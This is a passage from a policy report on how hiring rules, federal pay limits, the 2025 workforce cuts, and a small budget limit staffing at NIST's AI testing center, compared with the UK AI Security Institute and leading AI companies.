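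The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 lets universities, state governments, federally funded research centers and certain nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies. The two sides agree on who pays, and the lender can keep paying a salary above the federal ceiling. This makes the IPA one of the few ways for the Center to get a highly paid academic. For-profit companies are not eligible, so an engineer at OpenAI or Google would have to resign before joining the Center.

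Agencies can also lend staff to each other through arrangements called details, usually with the borrowing agency reimbursing the salary. Details bring in people who already have a security clearance and know the government, but other agencies have few AI specialists to lend, and the lending agency does without them in the meantime.

NIST also works with researchers it does not hire. Smith reported that in late 2025 it offered guest researcher posts and collaborations with nonprofits, as well as federal jobs at the Center. Universities also supply research associates. In August 2026, George Washington University's *PREP Research Associate* (2026) advertised a place at NIST, though not specifically at the Center, for a scientist in AI for cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

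### What the Center can pay

In its 2027 request, NIST budgets $143,913 for a band IV scientist, about a third of the way up that band, and $169,279 for a band V scientist, the bottom of that band. These figures match the starting salaries for grades 14 and 15 of the General Schedule.

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI commonly advertised salaries of $300,000 a year or more for research engineers, plus company shares. Those advertisements are already old for this field, so the gap between company and government pay is probably wider now.

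| What NIST could offer | Salary | Share of the company salary |
|---|---|---|
| Band IV, as budgeted | $143,913 | 48% |
| Band V, as budgeted | $169,279 | 56% |
| Top of band IV | $187,093 | 62% |
| Top of band V | $197,200 | 66% |
| Critical position pay, at the ceiling | $253,100 | 84% |
| Critical technical expert, at the ceiling | about $290,000 | 97% |

A recruitment bonus could narrow the gap. Agencies can generally pay up to 25 percent of salary for each year that a recruit agrees to serve, which would raise the budgeted band IV figure to about $180,000. The engineer would still take a 40 percent pay cut and give up the shares, which can be worth more than the salary.

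OPM (2026) announced a new effort to use critical position pay and wrote that even the $253,100 ceiling had not kept pace with private pay for certain exceptional skills. That ceiling is $109,000 above the budgeted salary for a band IV scientist.

The Center's pay can also look low beside that of other federal programs. Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the Tech Force offered between $150,000 and $200,000 to people with no degree and no minimum experience. At the budgeted rate, a band IV scientist, who needs at least a year of specialized experience, would earn less than the lowest-paid Tech Force recruit. NIST can offer more within the band, but it would have to find the extra money.

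If NIST paid all 31 people it wants in bands IV and V the top of their band, it would add about $1.2 million a year to a payroll of $4.95 million. Salaries for 15 critical technical experts at their pay ceiling would total about $4.35 million, nearly as much as for all 34 requested posts. The Center would therefore benefit from a higher ceiling only if it also got a larger budget or accepted a smaller staff.

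### Conditions other than pay

The Center hires only US citizens, which rules out many researchers in a field that draws heavily on foreign talent. Staff work in person in Washington or downtown San Francisco, though NIST allows other arrangements for some forms of collaboration. The San Francisco office makes recruitment easier because an engineer at one of the big AI companies could join without moving. Federal salaries there include a larger supplement for local costs, but the $197,200 ceiling still applies.

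Some jobs also require a security clearance. For the hacking post, NIST accepted only people who already held a top-secret clearance with access to "sensitive compartmented information", the most closely guarded intelligence. This avoided a wait of many months, but it limited the search mainly to people who had worked for the armed forces, an intelligence agency or one of their contractors, and it excluded experts who had spent their whole careers at AI companies.

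Company shares are a harder problem because a criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars federal employees from official work on matters that affect their own financial interests or those of a spouse or minor child. A former OpenAI engineer who kept a large holding could not help test OpenAI's models. The engineer might also be barred from work on a close competitor, because the result could affect the value of the shares.

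The engineer could sell the shares, stay out of the affected work or ask for a waiver. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and the usual exemption for holdings of up to $15,000 covers only publicly traded securities. Staying out of the work would make little sense in an office that mainly tests a few companies' models. The people who know those models best are therefore among the hardest for the Center to employ. The rule still serves a good purpose, because a test result would be hard to trust if the tester stood to gain from it.

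New employees file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after. They have to pass a drug test and may have to serve a one-year trial period. At the end of the trial, employment ends automatically unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". The dismissals of new federal employees in 2025 give cautious candidates reason to take that condition seriously.

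### The talent surge and the US Tech Force

The Biden administration began an AI talent surge in late 2023 to bring data scientists, software engineers and computer scientists into government. It reported 250 hires by October 2024, according to legal scholar Kevin Frazier's *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (2025). The task force in charge planned to hire more than 500 such experts between September 2024 and September 2025. Frazier wrote in February 2025 that planned dismissals at NIST had jeopardized the surge.

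The count of 250 covers AI practitioners across the government, and most agencies hire such people to use AI in their own work. The count shows that several hundred specialists would accept federal jobs, but not that they had the skills to test frontier models.

The Trump administration launched the US Tech Force in December 2025. OPM runs the program centrally and places mainly early-career technologists in agencies for two years. About 40 companies, including Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, help train them. OPM Director Scott Kupor wanted a first cohort of 1,000, possibly by the end of March 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026).

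By late May, the program had made 180 to 200 hires, but only ten people had started work. Its director, Kevin Hennecken, expected more than 100 to have started by June and 300 to 500 by the end of the summer, FedScoop (2026) reported. In June, about 60 had started. On 17 November, Kupor said "just about 500" were working in agencies, half the original goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

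The early delays came even though OPM told agencies to appoint the recruits under Schedule A, which generally takes less time than the roughly 100 days of an ordinary hire, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, blamed lengthy onboarding. Pete Waterman, who directs the government's security program for cloud services, wrote in a post that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult. He was temporarily placed on administrative leave because of the post, FedScoop reported.

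In August 2026, OPM told agencies to put technology recruitment at the center of their staffing plans and set a goal that at least 33 percent of outside hires be early-career workers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). Many of OPM's methods, including job notices shared by several agencies, were familiar from the Biden years (Newhouse, 2026, *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*).

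Neither the early-career goal nor the Tech Force suits the Center well. Of the 34 posts in the 2027 request, 31 are in the two highest bands, and the other three are for administrative and technical support. Junior engineers could build testing software under supervision, but they could not replace a specialist in cyber offense.

### The Center's hiring stop

The Center was recruiting for much of 2026. NIST published the three vacancy notices under the name CAISI, so they almost certainly date from before the Center was renamed in the autumn. Two of the job titles, member of technical staff and senior cyber offense specialist, also appear in the 2027 request. The Center was evidently trying to fill some of these roles before Congress had decided whether to fund more of them.

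The hiring stop at all six teams was still in place in early December. NIST had last updated the Center's careers page on 30 September. The only opening listed on the page is with the applied systems team, through a research associateship program run by the National Academies. The program accepts applications in February and August and offers temporary research places rather than ordinary federal jobs. The Center may still be bringing in people on loan or completing earlier hires, since neither requires an open vacancy.

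### Is pay the main obstacle?

Many people who have worked on federal AI policy think pay is a large part of the problem. Frazier recounts that Lynne Parker, a former deputy US chief technology officer who worked on AI policy in the first Trump administration, warned of a talent shortage and said much higher wages lured many experts to private laboratories. The salary comparison supports that view for experienced engineers, but it measures only what people would give up by joining the government, not how many refuse for that reason. NIST publishes no figures on declined offers, which would be the most direct evidence.

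No team at the Center is hiring, so pay cannot explain its present situation, and even doubling the pay ceiling would not restart hiring. The 2025 hiring freeze had a similar effect across the government, except for jobs that an agency could present as critical. Agencies need permission to hire before pay can make a difference, and since 2025 they have often lacked it.

The Tech Force is the best evidence that hiring speed matters apart from pay. By late May 2026, around 190 people had been through selection, but only ten were working. The program had advertised its salaries from the start, so low pay might have discouraged others from applying, but it does not explain the wait after selection. Most of these recruits were early in their careers. A senior researcher with several job offers would probably be less patient, so slow hiring may hurt recruitment at the Center more than at the Tech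 Force.

The evidence on mission is weaker. The talent surge and the Tech Force together attracted hundreds of people at federal salaries, and some of them presumably took a pay cut because they cared about the work. But the government's appeal may be fading. Newhouse (2026), in *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest*, reported that Kupor and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy urged students at Texas Christian University in November 2026 to consider federal careers while young workers' interest was waning. People who accept half a company salary to do public service may want some assurance that the job will still exist in a year.

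The obstacles probably differ by type of recruit. A salary of $150,000 to $200,000 is acceptable to a capable engineer early in a career, and permission to hire and the speed of hiring matter more. For someone with years of experience at a leading AI company, pay and the rules on shares are likely to be decisive once the Center starts hiring again. The Center needs only a few dozen people, so it could do well with the small minority of experts who would take the pay cut, if it has jobs open when they are willing to come.

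## The federal workforce cuts of 2025

The 22 major agencies that gave GAO full figures had 11 percent fewer employees in January 2026 than in December 2024. President Trump had ordered agencies to shrink, and they used several methods, which tend to remove different groups of employees. The Center was little more than a year old when the cuts began, and its parent agency lost a larger share of its staff than the government as a whole.

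### The four instruments

The cuts began with a hiring freeze in January 2025, which the administration has since extended indefinitely. A freeze stops an office from replacing people who leave, and it does the most damage where turnover is high or where an office is still filling its posts for the first time.

The government then offered employees deferred resignation on 28 January. Those who agreed to resign by 30 September could stop working and keep their salary and benefits until then, and those about to retire could stay on the payroll until the end of December. The offer was most attractive to people near retirement and to people confident of finding another job, as many AI specialists were. Agencies approved about 144,000 applications, but only about 129,000 people left this way. Some applicants changed their minds, and agencies canceled other approvals to avoid critical vacancies.

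Agencies also dismissed probationary employees, who have been in a job for less than a year or two and have little legal protection. Before 2025, an agency deciding whether to keep a probationary employee had to consider whether the person's performance or conduct was unsatisfactory. An executive order of April 2025 lets agencies also consider their own needs and goals, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026). Agencies no longer have to tell the employee what was wrong with their work. In June 2026, OPM maintained that dismissed probationary employees had no right of appeal until it issued a new rule.

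A reduction in force is the government's formal layoff procedure, which eliminates posts because of a reorganization or a lack of money or work. The White House told agencies to submit plans for large-scale reductions by 13 March and 14 April 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2025). Length of service counts in an employee's favor when an agency decides whom to lay off, so new staff are at risk under this procedure too. AIP's *The Week of March 17, 2025* (2025) warned that employees whom courts had just reinstated could face layoffs within weeks.

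### Why a new office is the most exposed

Suppose two offices have 30 employees each. One is decades old and hired three of its employees in the past year, while the other opened last year and hired 24 of its employees since then. If both dismiss these recent hires, who are still on probation, the old office loses 10 percent of its staff and the new one loses 80 percent. The new office may also lose its managers, because employees recently promoted to supervisor are on probation too. A hiring freeze then prevents it from replacing the people it lost.

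The Center was a new office, and Axios reported in February 2025 that most of its staff were still on probation.

At 11 agencies that GAO examined, 19 percent of probationary employees left in 2025, compared with 15 percent of all employees. Although probationary employees are easy to dismiss, nearly four-fifths of those who left had resigned or retired. The Department of Energy lost 34 percent of its probationary staff and 19 percent of its total staff, while the two rates were almost the same at the Department of Defense. GAO included the Commerce Department but did not report figures for NIST separately.

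### The losses across the government

GAO counted 377,722 departures and 127,360 hires at the 22 agencies between January 2025 and early January 2026, or about three departures for every hire.

| How employees left | Number | Share of departures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resignation or retirement | 172,527 | 45.7% |
| Deferred resignation | 128,589 | 34.0% |
| Other dismissals, including the end of temporary jobs | 39,848 | 10.5% |
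| Early retirement because of a reorganization or layoffs | 10,243 | 2.7% |
| Dismissal during probation | 6,697 | 1.8% |
| Reduction in force | 6,331 | 1.7% |
| Resignation or retirement to avoid dismissal or demotion | 2,235 | 0.6% |
| Transfers, deaths and other reasons | 11,252 | 3.0% |

The total number of departures overstates the effect of the cuts, because some employees would have left in any year and others had temporary jobs that were due to end. The net fall of nearly 256,000 employees is a better measure. Dismissals of probationary staff and reductions in force together made up less than 4 percent of departures. Most people resigned or retired, although many did so under the threat of layoffs.

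The Commerce Department shrank by 15 percent, from 48,804 employees to 41,606. The number of staff without finalized appointments, mostly newer employees, fell by 41 percent, from 8,010 to 4,691. Some had completed their probation, but the department was not hiring enough newcomers to replace them. It made 1,962 hires between July and early October 2025, and 81 percent of them were clerical. In the second half of the year, it hired 612 people in professional occupations and lost 1,512.

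The government also lost nearly 20,000 technology, data and telecommunications employees in 2025, according to GovExec's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds*. That is about 40 times the number of engineers the Tech Force had placed by November 2026. Most of those who left probably ran networks, databases and other ordinary systems, so the figure is a poor guide to how many AI specialists left. But agencies were losing technical staff while the administration was telling them to use more AI.

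OPM had even heavier losses. Its headcount fell by 1,052 people, or 35 percent, between December 2024 and March 2026, according to GAO (2026). Of those who left, 59 percent took deferred resignation and 57 percent had worked for the government for at least 11 years. OPM closed ten offices, and its workforce policy unit lost 45 percent of its FTEs between fiscal 2024 and 2026.

These losses could affect the Center because NIST needs OPM's approval for critical position pay and some other hiring exceptions. It is unclear whether approvals have slowed. OPM declined to meet GAO's auditors or answer their written questions, so GAO could not determine how the cuts had affected OPM's work.

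### Planned and actual dismissals at NIST

On 19 February 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss up to about 500 probationary employees. Some had already received verbal notice, but officials had not settled the final number. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported the same day that all of NIST's probationary staff expected to lose their jobs, and described the Center as "gutted", although the dismissals had not yet happened.

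On 3 March, the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees from NIST, about 15 percent of the number reportedly planned. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) gives NIST's workforce as roughly 3,400, so the dismissals cut it by about 2 percent. Axios (2025) found that 42 of the 73 worked in the offices that run the CHIPS program, which subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing, and that none of the 73 were technical staff.

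Nextgov/FCW's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gives the same numbers but describes the 42 as people hired under CHIPS Act provisions for experts in critical technologies, which would suggest that NIST did dismiss technical specialists. Axios' description is more likely to be right. The law limits NIST to 15 critical technical experts at a time, so most of the 42 must have had some other kind of appointment.

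#### The court rulings

Several courts considered the dismissals of probationary employees, and their rulings changed the status of NIST's staff more than once. Before 3 March, a federal court in California found that OPM lacked the authority to order other agencies to dismiss people, but its ruling covered only a handful of agencies and did not include NIST.

In mid-March, a judge in Maryland ordered a larger group of agencies, including NIST, to offer dismissed probationary employees their jobs back. The Commerce Department told the court that it had dismissed 791 of its roughly 9,000 probationary employees by 3 March, a total that probably includes the 73 from NIST. The department had reinstated 27 soon afterward and put the other 764 on paid leave after the order, News From The States reported. It planned to return them to full duty within a week.

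On 9 April, an appeals court allowed the dismissals to go ahead. Douglas and Volcovici report that a Commerce Department memo then restored the original dismissal dates for employees of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), another of the department's agencies. The memo came from the department's acting general counsel, so NIST's employees probably received the same treatment, but their article mentions only NOAA.

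The appeals court ruled in September 2025 that the states behind the Maryland case had no standing to sue. The same month, the California court ruled that OPM had acted unlawfully in directing the dismissals. The government appealed, and the case was still open in June 2026. *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026) explains that the California ruling came too late for many of the people affected, because the court did not require agencies to take them back.

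#### Voluntary departures

NIST lost far more people through resignation and retirement than through dismissal. More than 700 left in 2025, and the agency shrank by 17 percent, according to Zhang's analysis of OPM data. Only about 80 of them used deferred resignation. NIST completed no reductions in force, although the Commerce Department was one of three departments that together issued about 1,300 layoff notices during that autumn's government shutdown. A court blocked those notices, and Congress then canceled them.

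Even if none of the 73 dismissals was reversed, about 550 people left NIST in other ways, such as ordinary resignation, retirement or the end of a fixed-term job. NIST also made its own offers of early retirement and cash payments for leaving. Cybersecurity Dive reported that NIST's Computer Security Division lost more than 20 percent of its 95 federal employees within a few months through those offers and deferred resignation.

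Kevin Stine, director of the Information Technology Laboratory, which runs NIST's other AI program, said the laboratory lost about 89 people over the year and had 289 left, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The loss was nearly a quarter of its staff if it hired few replacements. One of its managers said the backlog in checking encryption products for the government had shrunk "in spite of the loss", but would be much shorter if the staff had stayed.

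### Fewer posts but more planned staff time

NIST's budget tables seem to contradict these losses. The research account lost authorized posts between fiscal 2025 and 2026, but its FTEs were due to rise. The figures below come from NIST's submissions for fiscal 2026 and 2027.

| Research account | Posts | FTEs | FTEs as a share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, enacted | 2,793 | 2,650 | 95% |
| 2025, actual | 2,675 | 2,218 | 83% |
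| 2026, as the administration proposed | 2,214 | 2,007 | 91% |
| 2026, after Congress set the budget | 2,450 | 2,281 | 93% |

In 2025 NIST had 457 more posts than FTEs, so it could give up 225 posts without dismissing anyone. The administration's 2026 proposal described part of its larger cut as the "strategic elimination of vacant positions". Removing a vacant post saves no salary, but it means NIST can't fill that post later.

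NIST's planned rise in FTEs for 2026 follows a fall in 2025. NIST used 432 fewer FTEs in 2025 than its 2024 budget provided for, a difference of 16 percent. The actual fall may have been smaller, because the 2024 figure is a plan. Even if NIST reached its 2026 target, it would be 369 FTEs below the 2024 budgeted level.

To raise its total by 63 FTEs and reach the target, NIST would also need more than 63 FTEs of new staff time. An employee who left halfway through fiscal 2025 counts as half an FTE in that year but as zero in 2026. If 300 people had left at that point, they would have contributed 150 FTEs to the 2025 total. NIST would then need 213 FTEs of new staff time in 2026, with a hiring freeze in force.

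Every research program at the agency lost posts except AI, which gained 12. Quantum science fell from 141 posts to 130, and biotechnology from 163 to 150.

### Losses at the Center

Neither Axios nor Nextgov/FCW reports how many of the 73 people dismissed on 3 March worked at the Center. At most 31 could have, because the other 42 worked in the CHIPS offices. If Axios is right that the 73 included no technical staff, the Center lost no scientists or engineers that day, though it might have lost some administrative or policy staff.

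Voluntary departures are harder to assess. The Center's first director announced her resignation in early February, before news of the planned dismissals. The remaining staff then spent weeks expecting to lose their jobs, while companies were eager to hire people with their skills. Some probably left as a result, as hundreds of others at NIST did that year. The estimate of 16 to 36 employees is for 2026, so it doesn't show how many employees the Center had before the cuts.

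It was also unclear in February whether the administration was targeting the Center because of its work or because its staff were easy to dismiss. Vice President Vance had just said in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Later events suggest that the administration did not aim to close the Center. It could have dismissed most of the staff with little legal difficulty, at least until the Maryland ruling, but it appears to have spared the technical staff. It then renamed the office and gave it more work. By December 2025 NIST was recruiting for the Center again.

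### The AI teams at the tax agency

The best documented effect of the cuts on an AI team was at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. The IRS uses AI for tasks including answering taxpayers' questions, selecting returns for audit and translating old computer code. It had 126 AI uses in June 2025, up from ten in August 2022, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

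The IRS chief technology officer's small team tested AI tools, such as ones that write code, for wider use. In January 2025 the team was supporting 11 AI uses. By May, half its staff had left and the IRS had not renewed two contracts that supplied extra workers. The chief technology officer paused or suspended support for ten of the 11 uses. The IRS later disbanded the team, GovExec reported.

The team lost half its staff but stopped supporting 91 percent of its projects. The two contracts account for part of this difference, though GAO does not separate their effect from that of the departures. Small technical teams are also fragile, because each project may depend on one or two people who know how it works. GAO's finding covers only the team's own support, so other units may have kept some of the ten tools running.

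The IRS's research unit also lost 63 people who worked on AI full-time or part-time, about 10 percent of the unit's staff. Most of them had designed, built or overseen AI projects. Three directors in the unit resigned, and the IRS put the head of AI in its technology department on leave. The team that oversees the agency's use of AI lost more than three-quarters of its employees and contractors, which left few people to check whether the agency was using AI responsibly.

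#### Why the losses were hard to reverse

The IRS dismissed some of its generative AI experts because they were probationary employees. It later rehired some of them, but others had already found work elsewhere. Many of those who returned moved to other IRS jobs because departures had left gaps there too.

The IRS could previously hire data scientists directly, but not under the freeze. It also had to follow a government-wide rule that allows one hire for every four departures, and its hiring plans gave priority to customer service and audit staff. Officials said they would have to train existing employees instead, which GAO thought could close some but not all of the gaps.

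Cuts outside the AI teams further hindered AI work at the IRS. The agency's procurement office lost more than 40 percent of its staff between May and June 2025, and about 80 percent of the agency's AI uses involved some contracting. The Treasury Department, which oversees the IRS, began requiring Secretary-level approval for new contracts. Every six months, staff now had to justify renewing a contract for a data platform that supports several AI tools. The IRS also canceled a translation tool without consulting the officials responsible for it.

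Fewer auditors could eventually make the IRS's AI less accurate. The agency trains some of its models on the results of past audits, so fewer audits mean less training data. One official said the agency might not use a model that selects returns to audit, because it might not have the staff to audit them.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in May 2025 that an "AI boom" would make up for at least part of the staff losses, FedScoop reported. GAO found that the IRS had not worked out which AI skills it needed or how to get them. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to draw up an AI workforce plan.

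The IRS uses AI to run a tax system, while the Center tests other organizations' models, so cuts may affect them differently. The IRS also lost about 40 percent of its technology staff, a much larger share than NIST lost overall. But the Center is a small technical office, with perhaps three to six people per team, and NIST hires under the same freeze, so the Center could have just as much trouble replacing a specialist.

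### The administration's reasons and exemptions

The administration presented the cuts as a way to make government cheaper and more efficient. In its budget submission for fiscal 2026, NIST wrote that a smaller laboratory program would let agencies meet their legal duties "in the most cost-effective manner possible" and let NIST invest in priorities such as AI and quantum science. The administration justified the April 2025 order on probation differently, arguing that new employees should have to show why keeping them is in the public interest.

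Critics replied that cutting the Center would save little. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy called the savings "trivial" compared with the harm to national security. He was right that the savings would be small, since the Center's budget of about $10 million was a little over 1 percent of NIST's research funding.

Frazier considered another possible defense of the cuts, that removing staff who were cautious about AI would speed up progress. He answered that NIST mainly carries out policies set by others in the administration. A president who wants a different policy can therefore assign the same specialists to it. The administration did this with the Center, whose testing continued under new priorities.

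The hiring freeze allowed exemptions for immigration enforcement, national security and public safety. The exemptions made a large difference where agencies used them. The Department of Homeland Security, which enforces immigration law, lost 27,934 people in 2025 but hired 25,728, so its workforce shrank by only 1 percent. AI work had no exemption of its own. The Center could argue that its tests of cyber and biological risks served national security, but the IRS could not make that argument for its data scientists.

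#### Did the administration protect AI work?

The administration favored AI over other fields at NIST. NIST said it planned to put $18 million of its flat 2025 research budget into AI and quantum science. In 2026, AI gained posts while other programs lost them. Stine said NIST would "adequately resource" emerging technologies and the administration's priorities even with fewer staff.

That protection was weaker in practice than on paper. NIST left a quarter of its AI appropriation unspent in 2025, and the laboratory responsible for much of its AI work lost 89 people. Making AI a budget priority can preserve a post but cannot stop the person in it from resigning. The claim of protection is even weaker outside NIST. The IRS lost AI staff through every route except formal layoffs, while the Treasury Department was telling its technology offices to adopt AI immediately.

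The March dismissals did not gut the Center, though it may have lost important people through resignations. The claim that the cuts gutted it rests mainly on reports from February 2025. Frazier, for example, wrote of the loss of about 500 AI experts, but NIST had only 81 AI posts that year, so most of the 500 must have worked on other things. The confirmed dismissals came to 73. "Gutted" better describes the IRS team, which lost half its people in four months and later ceased to exist.

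## Comparison with AI companies and the British institute

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic spent more than the Center's yearly budget on computing about every four hours. But most of what an AI company spends has little to do with safety, and an inspector can be much smaller than the firm it inspects. Britain has a far smaller economy than the United States, yet it gives its testing office about eight times as much money as the Center gets.

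### Money and staff side by side

The best company figures for 2026 come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in preliminary form on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion in the first half of 2026. Its costs on that measure, which excludes the shares Anthropic gives its employees, were therefore about $14.7 billion, or $29 billion a year at the same pace.

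| Organization | Spending per year | Computing alone | All staff | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Center | $10–11 million | – | 16–36 (estimate) | – |
| UK AI Security Institute | about $80 million | – | above 110 (estimate) | more than 100 in 2025 |
| Anthropic | about $29 billion | about $22 billion | about 5,000 | – |
| OpenAI | – | $600,000 per median researcher | – | – |
| METR | – | – | – | 86–91% of staff (estimate) |

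Anthropic's computing figure is four times the $5.6 billion it spent in the second quarter. The headcount is less certain. It dates from June 2026 and comes from Mentat's online news digest *The first frontier lab files*. The entry for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is based on a planning assumption by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. IFP assumed six to ten technical employees for each support employee and described this ratio as in line with METR and the British institute.

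The table has no total spending or headcount for OpenAI and no budget for METR. It also has no count of the people at either company who work on safety or testing, which would be the fairest comparison with the Center. Such a count would depend heavily on how that work is defined. An engineer who does safety work by training a model to refuse dangerous requests may also be making the model more pleasant to use, and a company could reasonably include or exclude that person.

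Still, if Anthropic assigned only 0.7 percent of its staff to safety and testing, it would match the highest estimate for the Center, 36 people. The true share is almost certainly larger, so Anthropic very likely has more people testing its own models than the Center has for all companies' models.

Anthropic spends about 2,900 times as much as the Center, but this gap is harder to interpret because a large part of Anthropic's spending on computing goes to answering customers' requests, which the Center does not do. The gap will probably widen. Tully counts $630 billion in contracts for future computing capacity, 70 percent of which Anthropic cannot cancel, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion.

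### What $10 million buys at OpenAI's rate of use

The amount of AI that a company's own researchers use is a better comparison, because the Center's staff also write code, run experiments and read through the results. AI agents can help with all three. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in November that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days.

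| Use of AI by one OpenAI researcher | Per day | Per year | Researchers that $10 million would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median in mid-August 2026 | $600 | $150,000 | 67 |
| Median reported in November 2026 | $2,400 | $600,000 | 17 |
| Highest reported in November 2026 | $23,000 | $5.75 million | fewer than 2 |

At this rate, the Center's $10 million would cover the AI use of about 17 median researchers, with nothing left for salaries. A NIST employee costs about $203,000 a year in pay and benefits, so each researcher's AI use would cost three times as much as the researcher. If the Center had to pay for both, it could afford 12 people, with almost nothing left over.

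Fortune (2026) gave the August figure as more than $600, and the highest figure comes from *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The median seems to have quadrupled within about three months, but some of the increase may be a difference in accounting, because Fortune described the August figure as computing costs and OpenAI's November figure uses list prices.

List prices are also higher than what OpenAI pays to use its models, since the company runs them itself and does not charge itself a profit. The Center pays the list price unless a company gives it free access or a discount.

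The Center's staff may not need AI as much as people who build models do, but testers without it would miss out on a growing amount of help. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 79 percent of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but only about a quarter of the harder coding tasks. Checking on a training run resembles supervising a long series of automated tests, so the Center might find agents useful for that even though they are unreliable at other work.

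The cost of these agents comes on top of the cost of running the model under test. The increase NIST requested for 2027 includes at most $5.9 million for computing, and that money must cover both costs as well as equipment and outside services. At OpenAI's rate, it would supply fewer than ten researchers.

### The British institute

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like the Center, it tests leading models before their release. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the Center's $10 million was about one-eighth of the institute's yearly budget, which puts that budget at about $80 million. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, gave the ratio as roughly one-tenth in mid-2025. Rounding and exchange rates could account for the difference,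 so it is not good evidence that the gap has narrowed.

The funding gap is about to grow. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute in October, which Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts to $161 million. The announcement does not specify the period the money covers. If the government spreads it over four years, the institute will have about $120 million a year, or 12 times the Center's $10 million. If it all arrives in one year, the institute will have 24 times the Center's funding that year.

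The AI Security Institute lists more than £15 million (roughly $20 million) in grants for outside research, in addition to its own studies. The Center's budget could not fund a program of that size.

#### How it recruits and pays

The British institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. At IFP's ratio of technical to support staff, its total staff would be at least 110, three to seven times the estimate for the Center. The institute describes itself as a research organization designed like a startup. It has hired people from the companies it tests, including Geoffrey Irving, an early senior recruit who had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

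In 2025 the British institute advertised technical jobs paying between £65,000 and £145,000. The pay combined an ordinary civil service salary with a "technical talent allowance", which for the most senior staff was larger than the salary. The allowance lets the institute pay specialists more without changing the pay scale for the rest of the department.

At the October 2026 exchange rate, £145,000 is about $195,000, slightly less than the $197,200 at the top of NIST's ordinary pay bands, so the British institute did not build its larger team by paying more than NIST can. Salaries are generally lower in Britain, which helps it recruit, although Google DeepMind is based in London and competes for the same people. The bigger difference is that the British government created the posts, funded them and kept filling them.

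#### More money without more power

Neither the institute nor the Center is a regulator. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to give the institute binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point where people use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*, a record of parliamentary questions. The institute can test more models in more depth than the Center can, but both depend on agreements with companies.

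The institute's extra capacity helps it track trends in AI capabilities. It recently measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability, and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Finding this trend required repeating comparable tests for more than a year, which is difficult for an office that loses staff or changes priorities during that time.

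### The $850 million figure

IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does. The figure helps show that the Center is small by international standards, but it has several problems as a target, including the arithmetic behind it.

US federal spending is about $7 trillion a year, roughly four times British public spending of about £1.35 trillion ($1.8 trillion). Multiplying the British institute's $80 million budget by four gives $320 million, much less than $850 million. The next table shows other ways of scaling up the institute's budget.

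| Basis of comparison | United States as a multiple of Britain | American equivalent of $80 million |
|---|---|---|
| Government spending | 3.9 | $310 million |
| Population | 4.9 | $390 million |
| Size of the economy | 7.7 | $620 million |
| IFP's figure | 10.6 | $850 million |

IFP does not show its calculation. It may have compared the whole federal budget with only part of British spending, such as departmental budgets, which exclude pensions and debt interest. It may also have used a higher figure for the institute. The federal total leaves out spending by state and local governments, which pay for many services that the British figure includes. Adding that spending would raise the first multiple to about six, still well below IFP's.

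Even a correct ratio would be a poor guide, because the cost of testing a model does not depend on the size of the country that tests it. The Center and the British institute have both evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the American test did not need four times as many engineers just because the federal budget is four times as large. Testing has a high fixed cost, so a small country will spend a larger share of its budget than a large country on the same program.

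The US has some reason to spend more than Britain. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so the US government has more firms to deal with and more to lose if one of them makes a serious mistake. But IFP's comparison leaves out other US agencies that study AI for their own purposes, including the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies, so it understates the government's total work on AI. The budget ratio alone doesn't show which of these considerations matters more.

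Britain found its program of about $80 million a year worthwhile and is now expanding it. The Center tests many of the same models for many of the same dangers with an eighth of the money, so it must test less, test less thoroughly or rely more on others.

### Does an overseer have to match the companies?

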